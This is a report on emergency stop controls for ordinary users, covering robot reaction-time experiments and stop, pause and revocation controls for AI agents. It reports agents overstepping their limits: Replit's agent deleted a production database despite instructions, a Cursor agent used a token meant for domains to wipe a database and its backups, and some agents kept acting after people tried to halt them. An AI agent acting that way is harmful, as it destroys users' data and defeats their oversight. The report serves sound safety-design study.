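# Kill switches that ordinary users understand and use

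## What a user's kill switch is and what it takes to work

A kill switch is any control that lets a person stop a running machine or program from acting. Examples include the red button on a lathe, the ignition button of a car, the mute button on a smart speaker and the stop button in an AI agent. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as email, a browser or a command line.

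How useful a kill switch is depends a good deal on where its user is. On a factory floor, the button is on the machine, and anyone present can press it, even a visitor. The owner of an AI agent running on a home computer may be out with only a phone. If the agent starts deleting the wrong files, she may find out late, she cannot reach the power cord, and her phone may offer only the chat window she used to assign the task. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 reported incidents, describes a similar case in Germany. An Alexa speaker began playing music at full volume at two in the morning while its owner was away. He could not stop it from his phone, and the music played until neighbours called the police, who went in and unplugged the speaker. Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, had the same problem in February 2026 with an agent that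 was deleting her email. She wrote, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, that she had to run to her computer.

### The kinds of control

An emergency stop is a physical control that halts a machine's dangerous motion. It is usually a red button on a yellow background, but ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that it can also be a rope, bar, handle or foot pedal. The international standard for these devices, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action trigger the stop, that the stop override the machine's other functions, and that the machine stay stopped until someone deliberately resets it. The design must also let people use the stop without considering what it will do, so they have to judge only that something is wrong.

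Interrupting an agent means stopping it in the middle of a task, whether or not it later resumes. A pause is an interruption that the user intends to be temporary. Both take effect immediately in principle, but designers still have to decide whether the agent aborts an action already under way or finishes the current step first. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which examined 22 agent systems, points out this choice. If the current step is a bank transfer, the choice can determine whether the money is sent.

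A button that pauses a system for a set time spares users from having to remember to switch it back on. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes lorry drivers whose automatic brake assistant reacts to cars merging in front of them. Some drivers switch the assistant off and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann also argues that when restarting is slow or expensive, people avoid using an emergency stop even when they would rather halt the process. He offers no measurements for this, but it fits the common experience of hesitating to reboot a computer.

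Revocation means withdrawing the access (a password, a token, a permission, a shared account) that lets a device, app, agent or person act. It does not depend on what the AI model produces. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that a model's output becomes an action only when ordinary software with the right credentials executes it, so removing the credentials blocks the action. But revocation does not undo earlier actions, such as sending an email, and data that has already been copied may remain available. Wang and colleagues cite Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which kept returning stored material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private.

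Stopping an agent does not restore what it has already deleted. That takes an undo function, which works only if the action left something to restore from. Google's Antigravity agent wiped a user's whole drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and recovery largely failed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes reversing an agent's actions in what it calls interruptibility, along with pausing, redirecting and stopping the agent.

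The remaining kind, the off setting, is a control chosen in advance that keeps a feature from running at all, such as a parental control that blocks an app. The user doesn't have to react quickly but does have to foresee the problem. Typing an instruction telling an agent not to do something can look like an off setting, but it is weaker. Wang and colleagues describe such an instruction as a request that the agent weighs against others. A company founder repeatedly told Replit's coding agent to make no changes, but it deleted his production database (the live data his company ran on).

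Some stop requests have the same weakness. An in-band stop is a message that the agent itself must read and obey. An out-of-band stop acts on the agent's process, power or access without the agent's cooperation, and the *Singapore Consensus* asks developers to build out-of-band shutdown mechanisms. The word "interruption" can make this difference easy to miss. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents, it means a new message that changes the task partway through, and the agent carries on under the revised instructions.

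### Six steps that must all succeed

A kill switch works only if the user notices the trouble, decides to stop the machine, finds the control and operates it. The control then has to take effect, and the user has to see that it has. If any of the first five steps fails, the machine keeps running, and if the last one fails, the user is wrong, or at least unsure, about whether it is running.

Users have trouble noticing that an agent needs to be stopped when they can't see what it is doing. One user who asked the agent Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs was gone. *Calm Agent* (2026), a design proposal, focuses on periods when the user is mainly occupied with something else, as people are when they delegate a long task to free up their time.

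People can also see the danger and still not press the switch. Perez recounts a death at Davis station, near Boston, in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without anyone pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days after a transit employee stopped the machine. Two riders had briefly pulled at him, so indifference does not fully explain what happened. The surveillance video does not show whether people overlooked the button or saw it and held back. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents are too few to show that the campaign helped. Training does not guarantee that people will act, either. Perez cites aviation research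 in which pilots broke off only about 3 percent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules required them to do so.

A user who finds the control may still be unable to use it. The owner of the Alexa speaker had a phone that should have worked but didn't. Perez imagines a worse case, in which an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system. A mechanical stop button would work for the child, as it does for anyone on an escalator.

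The machine must also respond when someone tries to stop it. Wang and colleagues found 42 incidents in which someone recognised a problem, but an attempt to stop the system, override it or hand over to a human failed to restore control. In one, an Australian telecoms firm's software kept sending technicians on needless visits while staff were trying to halt it. Even a halted agent can leave behind tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent, so a lack of activity on the screen is poor evidence that the stop worked.

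A kill switch works only if all six steps succeed, so their success rates multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step succeeds 90 percent of the time. The switch then works about 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53), so it fails nearly half the time even though no single step looks bad. Making one step perfect raises the total only to 59 percent. To reach 90 percent overall, every step would have to succeed about 98.3 percent of the time.

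This arithmetic assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at another. In practice, the steps are probably related. Someone who panics may both take longer to find the button and fumble it. When failures happen on the same occasions, more of the other occasions are free of failure. With each step at 90 percent, the true overall success rate could be anywhere from 40 percent, if no two failures ever coincide, to 90 percent, if they always do.

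The user must also have enough time to use the switch. A coding agent running in the programming tool Cursor deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds, using an access token that someone had issued for managing web domains. Wang and colleagues count 60 incidents in which the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it, 54 of them involving agents that worked largely on their own. A stop button is close to useless against a failure that fast, so protection has to come from a narrower permission or an off setting chosen beforehand.

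### Discoverable, legible and trusted

A control is discoverable if a person can work out that it exists, where it is and how to operate it. The term comes from design. Don Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* pairs discoverability with understanding, which is knowing what everything means and how to use the product. Discoverability is mainly about finding the control and partly about operating it. Making a control easy to find can also make it easier to misuse. For years, Washington's transit authority did not publicize its escalator stop buttons because officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

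Legibility is closer to what Norman calls understanding. A control is legible if the user can tell what the machine is doing, what the control will do to it, and afterwards whether it has worked. Legibility therefore matters at the first and last steps, and also in between, when a user has to choose between buttons marked "pause", "stop" and "close". For agents, it depends largely on a running display of the agent's actions. Feng and colleagues say such a display can help users spot unsafe behaviour and intervene, but warn that too little detail undermines oversight and too much overwhelms people.

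People press a stop control more readily if they believe that it will work and that pressing it will not make matters worse. The ISO rule about not having to consider the effects is partly meant to give them that confidence. Herrmann uses "over-trust" for trust in an AI system that exceeds its reliability, and "under-trust" for trust that falls short of it. A person who over-trusts the machine will be slow to suspect it. Users can also trust the stop control itself too little and hesitate to press it, or trust it too much and walk away without checking that it worked.

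None of these properties covers the fifth step, which is whether the control takes effect. That depends on wiring and software, and an agent can keep running after a user presses a button that is easy to find, plainly labelled and widely trusted.

*Improving a human-computer dialogue* (Molich and Nielsen, 1990) made part of this a rule for software design. One of its nine principles for usable programs, "Provide Clearly Marked Exits", is that people should always be able to see a way out of wherever the program has taken them. Molich and Nielsen reasoned that people pick the wrong function by accident and then need a marked "emergency exit" that spares them a long exchange with the program. Another principle, on feedback, is that the system should keep users informed about what is going on, which corresponds to the sixth step.

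The two men based the principles on their own experience, and their survey tested designers' knowledge, not whether marked exits help users. They asked 77 designers, programmers and others to criticise a mock telephone directory with 30 known problems, including a first prompt that the user might have no way to leave. On average, they found 37 percent of the problems. Problems with exits seem hard to spot even for people looking for them. Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, reported that evaluators had more difficulty applying the rules on exits and user errors than the other rules. His later list, in *Nielsen's Ten Usability Heuristics*, renames the rule on exits "User control and freedom" and adds support for undo and redo.

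Cohoon, a user experience researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, applies the 1990 rule directly to the stop buttons of AI agents and chatbots (Cohoon, 2026). The rule carries over well, but an agent keeps working while its user looks for the way out, which the telephone directory of 1990 did not. If the user takes a minute to find a marked exit, the agent can make another minute's worth of deletions.

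### Whose control, and what kind of evidence

A non-expert user is someone with no special training in the machine at hand, such as the buyer of a smart speaker, her children and guests, or a passenger on an escalator. As Wang and colleagues point out, earlier research on supervising automation dealt largely with trained operators of fixed-function machines, whereas the user of an agent gives it open-ended tasks in everyday language. *Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI* (Chandra and Navneet, 2025), a review without experiments, pays particular attention to elderly people, children and neurodivergent people living with household agents, and calls for robust override controls. Yue's case suggests that expertise in a related field offers limited protection.

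This report is about kill switches controlled by the person using the machine or standing next to it. A kill switch may also belong to the operator who runs a service, the developer who built the system, or a government. The public argument over an "AI kill switch" is mostly about control by developers and governments. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* describes one example, a bill before the US Congress.

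Evidence about such controls comes from models, laboratory experiments, device studies and surveys. Models calculate how long a stop takes from assumed speeds for each step. They show which steps take the most time, but the speeds have to be measured separately. Laboratory experiments can establish that changing a button changes what people do, though the danger is usually simulated. Device studies test real products with people, for instance to find out whether they can tell that a camera is off. Surveys reach far more people and record what they know and what they think they would do, which may differ from how they would act with an agent halfway through their inbox.

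Audits check whether a product has the control its maker describes and whether it works, but they don't show that an ordinary user would find it. Usage records show how often people press stop, on a scale no laboratory can match, but mostly not why. Incident reports trace a failure from first sign to final damage, which proves that it can happen. They don't show how often it happens. Wang and colleagues caution that their counts describe the public record, which rarely includes failures that nobody noticed or that an organisation caught internally. Standards and laws set out what a manufacturer has to build, but testing is still needed to learn whether an untrained person can use it.

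## A model of how fast people stop a machine and when they decide to

In the 1980s, people who programmed industrial robots often worked close to the moving arm, with a stop button on a handheld control box. A Swedish study had found 15 accidents among 270 robots in two and a half years, or about one for every 45 years of a robot's operation, a slightly worse record than that of industrial presses. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, set out to calculate when a person could stop such an arm in time. Their model divides the person's reaction time, T, into three parts:

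T = Tp + Td + Tm

The time a person takes to stop the machine, T, is the sum of three parts: Tp, the time to see the movement and recognise it as dangerous; Td, the time to decide whether to press the button; and Tm, the time to move the hand to it. A machine's arm at distance d, approaching at speed v, arrives after d/v. If T is at least d/v, the stop comes too late and the arm hits the person.

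The arm also hits a person who wrongly decides that nothing is amiss, because the hand then never moves. A stop can't be both late and missing, so for any dangerous movement the two probabilities add up:

chance of injury = chance of a late stop + chance of a wrong decision

Helander and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that measured how fast people stop a robot. People pressed a button that should have made the robot rise, but it came towards them instead. They hit the stop after 0.53 seconds on average. To allow for slow reactions, the experimenters added two standard deviations, which gave 1.42 seconds. In that time, an arm moving at 14 centimetres a second covers about 20 centimetres, and a worker's face might be 20 to 30 centimetres away. At 25 centimetres a second, the limit in the American and international standards of the time, the arm covers about 35 centimetres. Helander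 and colleagues called that limit arbitrary.

Perception usually takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, and longer when the movement is hard to see. Helander and colleagues expected perception time to depend on the arm's speed, size and contrast with the background, and on what else the person was doing. In their pilot experiment, nine men reacted in about 400 milliseconds to a slow arm and about 250 milliseconds to an arm moving three times as fast, but the fast arm still travelled further before it stopped.

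### Reaching the button

For the hand movement, the model uses Fitts's law, a standard formula for how long people take to hit a target:

Tm = I log₂(D/S + 0.5)

D is the distance from the hand to the button, S is the size of the button, and I is a constant of about 70 to 120 milliseconds. For a button 4 centimetres wide and 40 centimetres away, D/S is 10. With I at 100 milliseconds, the movement takes 100 × log₂(10.5), or about 340 milliseconds. Over the whole range of I, it takes between 240 and 410 milliseconds.

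Only the ratio of distance to size matters, so doubling the button's width helps exactly as much as halving the distance. Either change cuts the time by roughly 90 milliseconds, to about 250. A machine arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels a little over 2 centimetres in those 90 milliseconds, so stopping it that much sooner could spare someone's fingers. But the law covers only the movement of a hand to a button within reach. It leaves out searching a menu or walking to another room, which can take far longer than the movement itself when the machine is software.

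### Deciding to press it

Helander and colleagues model the decision using signal detection theory, which describes how people choose between two answers when the evidence is ambiguous. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, illustrate the theory with a commuter who looks out of the window each morning and decides whether to cycle or drive to work. The commuter has to choose how grey the sky must be before taking the car, and any choice will sometimes be wrong because only some grey skies bring rain.

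A person watching a machine faces the same problem, with four possible outcomes. Stopping a machine that is in trouble is a hit, and letting it run is a miss. Stopping a machine that is working properly is a false alarm, and letting it run is a correct acceptance. For kill switches, a miss is called a missed stop and a false alarm is called a false stop.

Two quantities, sensitivity and the threshold, determine how often each outcome occurs. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how different trouble looks from normal running. The theory places the evidence on a single scale, where it follows one bell curve during normal running and another during trouble, and d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The threshold is the point on that scale beyond which the person stops the machine. Lowering it catches more trouble but also causes more false stops, so improving both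 at once requires a higher d′.

The best threshold depends on how common trouble is and what each mistake costs. Suppose that trouble occurs in a share p of cases, that a missed stop costs M and that a false stop costs F, each compared with making the right decision. Let L be the number of times likelier the evidence is if the machine is in trouble than if it is fine. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is in trouble are then L × p/(1 − p). Stopping is the better choice when those odds multiplied by M exceed F, which means when

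L > (1 − p)/p × F/M

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, applies the same rule to people checking AI-assisted work. Its version has separate terms for the value of correct decisions. Here, M and F already include that value.

Suppose a machine is in trouble in 1 percent of cases, the user has a d′ of 2, and a missed stop causes a loss of 50. If a false stop causes a loss of 1, the user should stop once L passes 99 × 1/50, or 1.98. This threshold is 1.34 standard deviations above the average for normal running, and about 75 percent of real trouble falls beyond it. If a false stop causes a loss of 10, L has to reach 19.8, which raises the threshold to 2.49 standard deviations, and only about 31 percent of real trouble falls beyond it.

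| | A false stop costs 1 | A false stop costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of trouble at which stopping is worthwhile | 2% | 17% |
| Real trouble that the user stops | 75% | 31% |
| Normal running that the user stops | 9% | 0.6% |

People let more real trouble continue when they lose more by stopping the machine. The user in the right-hand column sees the same evidence and weighs it perfectly, but she lets more than two thirds of real trouble continue because she would lose so much by stopping.

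When a false stop has only minor consequences (a low F), a user who sees 10,000 cases, 100 of them real trouble, makes about 890 false stops, or 12 for every real problem she catches. That is the best she can do with evidence of this quality. An employer or designer who treats each false stop as a blunder in effect raises F, so she will make fewer false stops but also catch fewer real problems.

Helander and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about factories. If workers expect a heavy penalty for restarting the robot, or feel pressure to "keep the line moving", they may set their threshold for stopping it too high and get hurt. Managers can change these penalties and pressures through instructions and feedback, whereas raising d′ takes a more conspicuous signal or a more skilled observer. In the example, raising d′ from 2 to 3 would let the user who faces a heavy penalty for stopping catch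 about 69 percent of trouble. Making that penalty small would let her catch slightly more, even with d′ still at 2.

### Whether people behave this way

People only partly follow the rule for the best decision. Helander and colleagues cite several studies in which people chose less extreme thresholds than the theory recommends, and they add a term for this conservatism. If a user moves only halfway from a neutral threshold to the best one, the two catch rates become 79 and 43 percent, which is a smaller gap but still a large one. Lynn and colleagues report that people do not easily adapt their thresholds to the payoffs in an experiment.

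Payoffs have some effect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, an experiment on finding objects among distractors, unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets faster and more accurately than equal rewards did. But a target's frequency influenced them more than its reward did.

That matters for kill switches, because most machines work properly most of the time. In the example with the expensive stop, if trouble were ten times as common, the catch rate would rise from 31 to about 76 percent. Experiments on visual search show a change in the same direction. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a study in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did.

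Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable difference from novices. Smaller studies found bigger shifts in the evidence people required, so the average may overstate the effect, but it would be surprising if people required less evidence when targets were rare.

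The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Someone who uses an agent every day gets similar feedback, because each task that ends well confirms that there was no reason to stop the agent. None of these experiments involved stopping a machine, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also treats the monitoring of AI systems as signal detection. It says that how people interpret warning signs depends partly on what they think they would lose by making an error or by intervening. If this is right, the prospect of a large loss from stopping a machine raises the user's threshold for stopping it and may also lead the user to read an ambiguous sign as harmless.

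### Pausing instead of stopping

In this model, Herrmann's claim that people avoid an emergency stop because restarting is awkward is about F. He proposes a third choice between shutting the machine down and letting it run. *Intervention User Interfaces* (Schmidt and Herrmann, 2017) defines an intervention as a user action that diverts a running automated system from its predefined behaviour. An intervention should take effect immediately and be easy to end, so that the system can resume what it was doing.

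A driver whose car is parking itself might see small children coming, stop the car and let it continue when they have passed. Herrmann places this at the lowest of six levels of mental effort, since the driver only has to decide when the car should resume. At higher levels she might steer herself for a while, or change a setting to see what happens. Schmidt and Herrmann want the interface to show whether an intervention is under way and how the person and the machine share control. They also want users to be able to return to automatic operation without having to remember what the system was doing before.

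If a pause causes a loss of 1 and a full stop a loss of 10, the earlier arithmetic applies directly, and the user catches 75 percent of trouble instead of 31 percent. The user can also pause the machine when they see only a 2 percent chance of trouble, look at what it has done, and then decide whether to shut it down, with better evidence and no deadline. Nobody has shown that this happens in practice. Herrmann acknowledges that no complete intervention interface yet exists to test, and that exceptional problems are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

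A pause that allows the machine to resume may also leave a faulty process running. In Herrmann's design, the system stays active in the background and can start again when a preset time runs out. That suits his example of a lorry's brake assistant, which protects people while it is on. But if an agent is deleting the wrong files, a timer that restarted it would restart the deletions. Herrmann also suggests that a system might end an intervention by itself if the intervention could lead to danger. That would let a faulty agent decide whether to resume, even though the user no longer trusted it.

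Waiting does not fix the fault either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, uses the term "contamination" for when an agent keeps an erroneous state and reuses it in later steps. An agent that misread its instructions before a pause is likely to keep that misreading afterward.

We can use the model to estimate roughly how much this weakness matters. Suppose a pause causes a loss of 1 but ends only half of the faults, because in the other half the agent resumes and does the same damage. Pausing in a case of real trouble then prevents an average loss of 25 instead of 50. A user who knows this should pause in about 62 percent of such cases. Since half of those pauses fail, she ends about 31 percent of the trouble, the same share as with a full stop that causes a loss of 10. With these numbers, the pause ends more trouble than the full stop only if it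 works on more than half of the faults.

How a pause ends should therefore depend on whether the machine is more dangerous running or stopped. A brake assistant should turn back on by itself. An agent with access to someone's files should stay paused until the user restarts it, as ISO requires of a machine after an emergency stop, and the screen should also let the user end the task permanently. Saving the agent's place in the task would still keep most of the benefit of a stop that is easy to reverse.

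### An email agent that deletes two messages a second

The 1987 model ends when the hand reaches the button. With software, the control may also need time to take effect, so the time to stop has four parts: noticing, deciding, reaching the control and waiting for it to work. The damage is the agent's speed multiplied by the total time.

Suppose an email agent starts deleting two messages a second that its user wants to keep. She notices after 20 seconds and takes 5 more to decide to stop it. If the only control is on her computer, she needs a minute to get there, as Summer Yue did when she had to run to hers. With a working control on her phone, she needs 3 seconds.

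| | Control on the computer | Control on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 20 s | 20 s |
| Deciding | 5 s | 5 s |
| Reaching the control | 60 s | 3 s |
| Taking effect | 1 s | 1 s |
| Time to stop | 86 s | 29 s |
| Messages lost | 172 | 58 |

The phone control saves 114 messages. A button she could reach instantly would save only 6 more. Of the 58 messages she still loses with the phone control, 40 disappear before she notices anything. An alert that cut the noticing time to 10 seconds would save 20.

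The condition for injury by the robot arm has an equivalent here, with the number of messages divided by the rate of deletion replacing distance divided by speed. An inbox of 150 messages is empty after 75 seconds, so the user who goes to her computer arrives too late to save any. The user with the phone saves 92.

All this assumes that she decides to stop the agent. Suppose instead that she sometimes misjudges the signs and lets it run, and then loses all 1,000 messages in her inbox. If she stops the agent from her phone in 75 percent of such episodes, she loses about 294 messages per episode on average. If she stops it just as often but can only do so from her computer, she loses about 379. If stopping has such large drawbacks for her that she does it in only 31 percent of episodes, she loses about 708, even with the phone in her hand. In this invented case, her willingness to stop the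 agent matters more than the minute it takes to reach the computer.

### What the model leaves out

The model fits someone who is calm, knows where the button is and is already watching the machine. The nine men in the pilot experiment were told to hit the button if the arm went too far, and practised on two overruns first. A visitor or a new user has to find the control before Fitts's law applies, and may find the wrong one. "Pushing the wrong controls" was a common cause of the Swedish robot accidents.

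The equations also leave out panic and habit. A frightened person may decide quickly and then fumble, producing a short Td and a long Tm, but the model has no term linking the two. Someone used to ending programs by closing the window may do the same with an agent and leave it running out of sight. Adding up average times for each stage would miss both failures.

The model includes divided attention but doesn't quantify it. Helander and colleagues list the person's main task among the influences on perception, but they call it the most difficult one to fit and give no value for it. With automation, it may be the largest influence. Schmidt and Herrmann argue that people find it hard to monitor an automatic system for a long time and then react in a crisis, and that there is little sense in watching a system that is doing what its user expects.

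Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied the attention of 60 people as they searched for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 percent of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. This may be compatible with the higher thresholds that Caruso and colleagues found. A person who answers "nothing there" while thinking of something else makes fewer hits and fewer false alarms, which can look like a cautious threshold in the statistics. The remedies differ, however. A less disruptive stop helps someone who is watching but hesitating, while someone whose mind is elsewhere needs an alert.

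The model also depends on a clear distinction between a machine that is in trouble and one that isn't. This is clear enough when a robot arm has gone past its target, but often unclear with agents. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three trained annotators used the same written criteria to review one agent's 56 actions on a debugging task, and their agreement on where to interrupt it was only slightly better than chance. If trained people reviewing a record can't agree on the right moment, counting a user's hits and misses becomes partly a matter of opinion.

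Users may miss a real fault because nothing they are looking at reveals it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who oversaw agents' work on programming tasks. They tested the code and looked over its results, but not in ways that could have revealed a hidden fault. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a great deal. When a fault leaves no trace in what the user sees, d′ is zero. Making it easier to stop the machine doesn't help her tell good runs from bad ones, so her best rule is either to stop every time or never to stop.

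## Experiments on emergency stop buttons and release-to-stop controls

In a 1984 experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues, seven male students, three women and one older person took an average of 0.53 seconds to stop a robot that moved the wrong way. Accounts differ on how they stopped it. Helander and colleagues say the participants pressed a stop button. Helander and Karwan (1987), in *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, a longer report on the same project, say the participants let go of the button they were holding down to move the robot. If this more detailed account is right, 0.53 seconds is the average time people took to release a button already under a finger. Moving a hand to a separate stop button would take longer.

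The allowance of 1.42 seconds for slow reactions was two standard deviations above the average, so one standard deviation was about 0.45 seconds, nearly as large as the average. If the times followed a bell curve, about 12 percent would be below zero, so the real distribution must have been lopsided, with some very slow reactions. On a bell curve, only about 2 percent of reactions would take longer than 1.42 seconds, but in a lopsided distribution with the same average and spread, the share could be as high as 20 percent. That weakens the case for the Japanese speed limit of 14 centimetres a second, which was based on nearly everyone stopping the arm within 1.42 seconds.

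In the pilot experiment by Helander and colleagues, the arm moved to a target and back 20 to 30 times per trial, and three of those movements, at random points in the trial, went past the target. The average overrun was 6 centimetres at a speed of 15 centimetres per second and 10.9 centimetres at 45 centimetres per second. Tripling the speed less than doubled the overrun because the nine men reacted faster at the higher speed. Reaction time cannot fall to zero, however, so above some speed the overrun must grow almost in proportion to the speed.

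People also seem to be poor judges of how much room they need. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment in which Nagamachi asked students to stand as close to an approaching robot arm as they thought safe. Their median distance was 1.3 centimetres when the arm moved at 14 centimetres a second, and 19.5 centimetres when it moved at 46. That left them 0.09 and 0.42 seconds before contact, both shorter than Sugimoto's average time to stop. Helander and Karwan suspect that people might judge the danger differently at work than in a university laboratory.

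### Attention, light and age

Someone programming a robot usually has other things to look at. *A study of human performance* (Beauchamp, 1989) measured how far a robot arm travelled before five students and four industrial workers stopped it. The arm travelled further when another task took more of their attention, and when the movement began at the edge of their vision. Very dim light (10 lux) also delayed them, but brightening the room beyond 100 lux made no difference. Beauchamp recommended a speed limit of 17 centimetres a second, when people are nearby, for robots without a release-to-stop control, which lets the machine run only while the user holds or wears it.

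All these overrun distances come from people who pressed the button. In *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast*, Etherton and Sneckenberger also set out to count the times people failed to respond to a movement they should have detected. They tested nine men aged 20 to 30, varying the robot's speed, its contrast with the background, and the cost of a decision to the men.

Average reaction times leave out failures to respond, which can be common. In *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged*, Fukaya (1993) seated people beside a small industrial robot and asked them to strike a key, which stood in for an emergency stop, when the robot started to move. People who watched the robot from half a metre away took 0.61 seconds to respond. People who could only hear it missed 30 percent of the starts and took 0.89 seconds to respond to the rest. At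 a metre and a half, they missed half of the starts.

People also took roughly 0.3 seconds longer to respond when their hand was not already on the key. When they had nothing else to do, they responded in 0.39 seconds with a hand on the key and 0.72 seconds with the hand elsewhere. When they were reading and had to wait two or three minutes for the robot to move, the times were 0.61 and 0.92 seconds. Fukaya points out that people who work near a machine will usually have their hands on the work.

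For the main experiment, Fukaya used a larger robot and compared nine people aged 64 to 75 with four aged 22 to 24. The participants held the stop button, so they did not have to reach for it. Some watched for the movement, and some felt for it with their other hand on the robot's arm.

| How they noticed the movement, and what else they did | Aged 64 to 75 | Aged 22 to 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Watching, no other task | 0.26 s | 0.24 s |
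| Watching, reading numbers aloud | 0.38 s | 0.31 s |
| Touching, reading numbers aloud | 0.30 s | 0.23 s |
| Touching, doing mental arithmetic | 0.44 s | 0.29 s |

The two age groups did not reliably differ in speed when they only had to monitor the robot. The older group was slower when people also had a second task, but age still poorly predicted any one person's speed, since three of the nine older people were about as fast as the young ones.

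Touch was faster than sight, probably because the machine's moving arm drags the hand along and interrupts whatever the person is doing. A person who is reading can easily overlook a movement at the edge of vision. The drawback is that the person has to touch a machine that may be about to do something dangerous, although an outstretched arm keeps the rest of the body at a distance.

Fukaya then asked whether these times were short enough. A person standing half a metre from the robot would have about half a second to react if it moved out of control at full speed. Adding three standard deviations to the averages for mental arithmetic gives 0.56 seconds for the younger group and 0.86 for the older one, so both are too slow. Fukaya did not think employers could solve this by choosing older workers who tested well, because attention fades when nothing happens for a long time. He wanted a device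 to monitor the machine in the worker's place.

### Button size, position and guards

Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, timed only the movement of the hand. A teach pendant is the control box a person holds while programming a robot. Manufacturers were putting its stop button on the front, the sides or the top. Twelve men aged 21 to 30 held a mock pendant and kept three fingers on a touch pad while watching a robot work. When the robot moved erratically, they let go of the pad and hit the stop button. Collins tested ten button positions and two button sizes, about 1.3 and 2.5 centimetres across.

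The men took 0.11 to 0.14 seconds to reach a button on the front of the pendant and up to 0.17 seconds to reach one on the top or a side, where the hand had to change direction. The larger button was faster in every position, but only by about 0.01 seconds on average, in which time an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels a quarter of a centimetre. Moving the button from the slowest position to the fastest saved about 0.05 seconds, or a little over a centimetre of arm movement.

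Fitts's law predicts a much larger benefit from size. Doubling the button's width should save 0.06 to 0.11 seconds when the hand starts 10 centimetres away. The men may have struck the button with several fingers or the whole hand, which would make both sizes easier to hit than their widths suggest. If so, the law's prediction of the time saved is too high for a practised person who slaps at the button.

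Collins's subjects had practised 20 stops and knew where to reach. Helander and Karwan visited a factory where two operators worked with two robot models from the same manufacturer. The pendants had very different layouts, which the operators found confusing, and the keys on one gave no sensation when pressed, so it was hard to tell whether a press had registered. An operator who reaches for the place where the other pendant has its button can lose much more time than the 0.05-second difference between positions.

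Size may matter more for whether the press succeeds at all. A 1986 experiment with common types of machinery stop button measured response times and counted failed attempts. People pressed an unguarded button faster than one with a guard around it, and failed less often. A mushroom-shaped button about 7.6 centimetres across also did better than a flat, unguarded one of 2.2 centimetres. Changing the surface of the mushroom head reduced failures further under adverse conditions.

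People also press stop buttons by accident, with an elbow or a passing trolley. A guard, a hinged cover or having to hold the button down prevents some of these false stops, but makes a genuine stop slower and more likely to fail. If the button had to be held for three seconds, as on some car ignitions, a robot arm moving at 14 centimetres a second would travel another 42 centimetres, more than enough to reach a programmer's face.

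Whether a guard is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of mistake happens and what it costs. Suppose that a guard would prevent *a* accidental stops a year, each costing F. Emergencies occur *e* times a year, the guard makes a share *g* of emergency presses fail, and each failure costs M. The guard is worthwhile only if

aF > egM

If someone stops a machine by accident once a month, and each stop costs 200 dollars, the yearly cost is 2,400 dollars. If an emergency occurs once in ten years and a missed stop costs a million dollars, a guard against accidental presses pays for itself only if it causes fewer than 2.4 percent of emergency presses to fail.

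These numbers are invented, but they suggest why guards may be more popular than they should be. Workers would notice at once that the monthly interruptions had ended. At a failure rate of 2.4 percent, the guard would cause one missed stop in about 400 years of operation, so workers at any one factory could not learn from experience that the rate was really 5 percent, which would make the guard a mistake.

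Designers can also make a machine harder to restart instead of harder to stop. In *Ergonomic Operational Requirements of Emergency Stop Switches*, Matsumoto, Takeshita and colleagues describe a button that locks when pressed and needs a deliberate twist or pull to release. On older models, something brushing against a locked button could occasionally turn and release it. Their button's resistance rises sharply partway through the turn, so a light knock is less likely to release it. They work for IDEC, which makes the switches, and they support the design with measurements of force and torque but report no test of how people use it.

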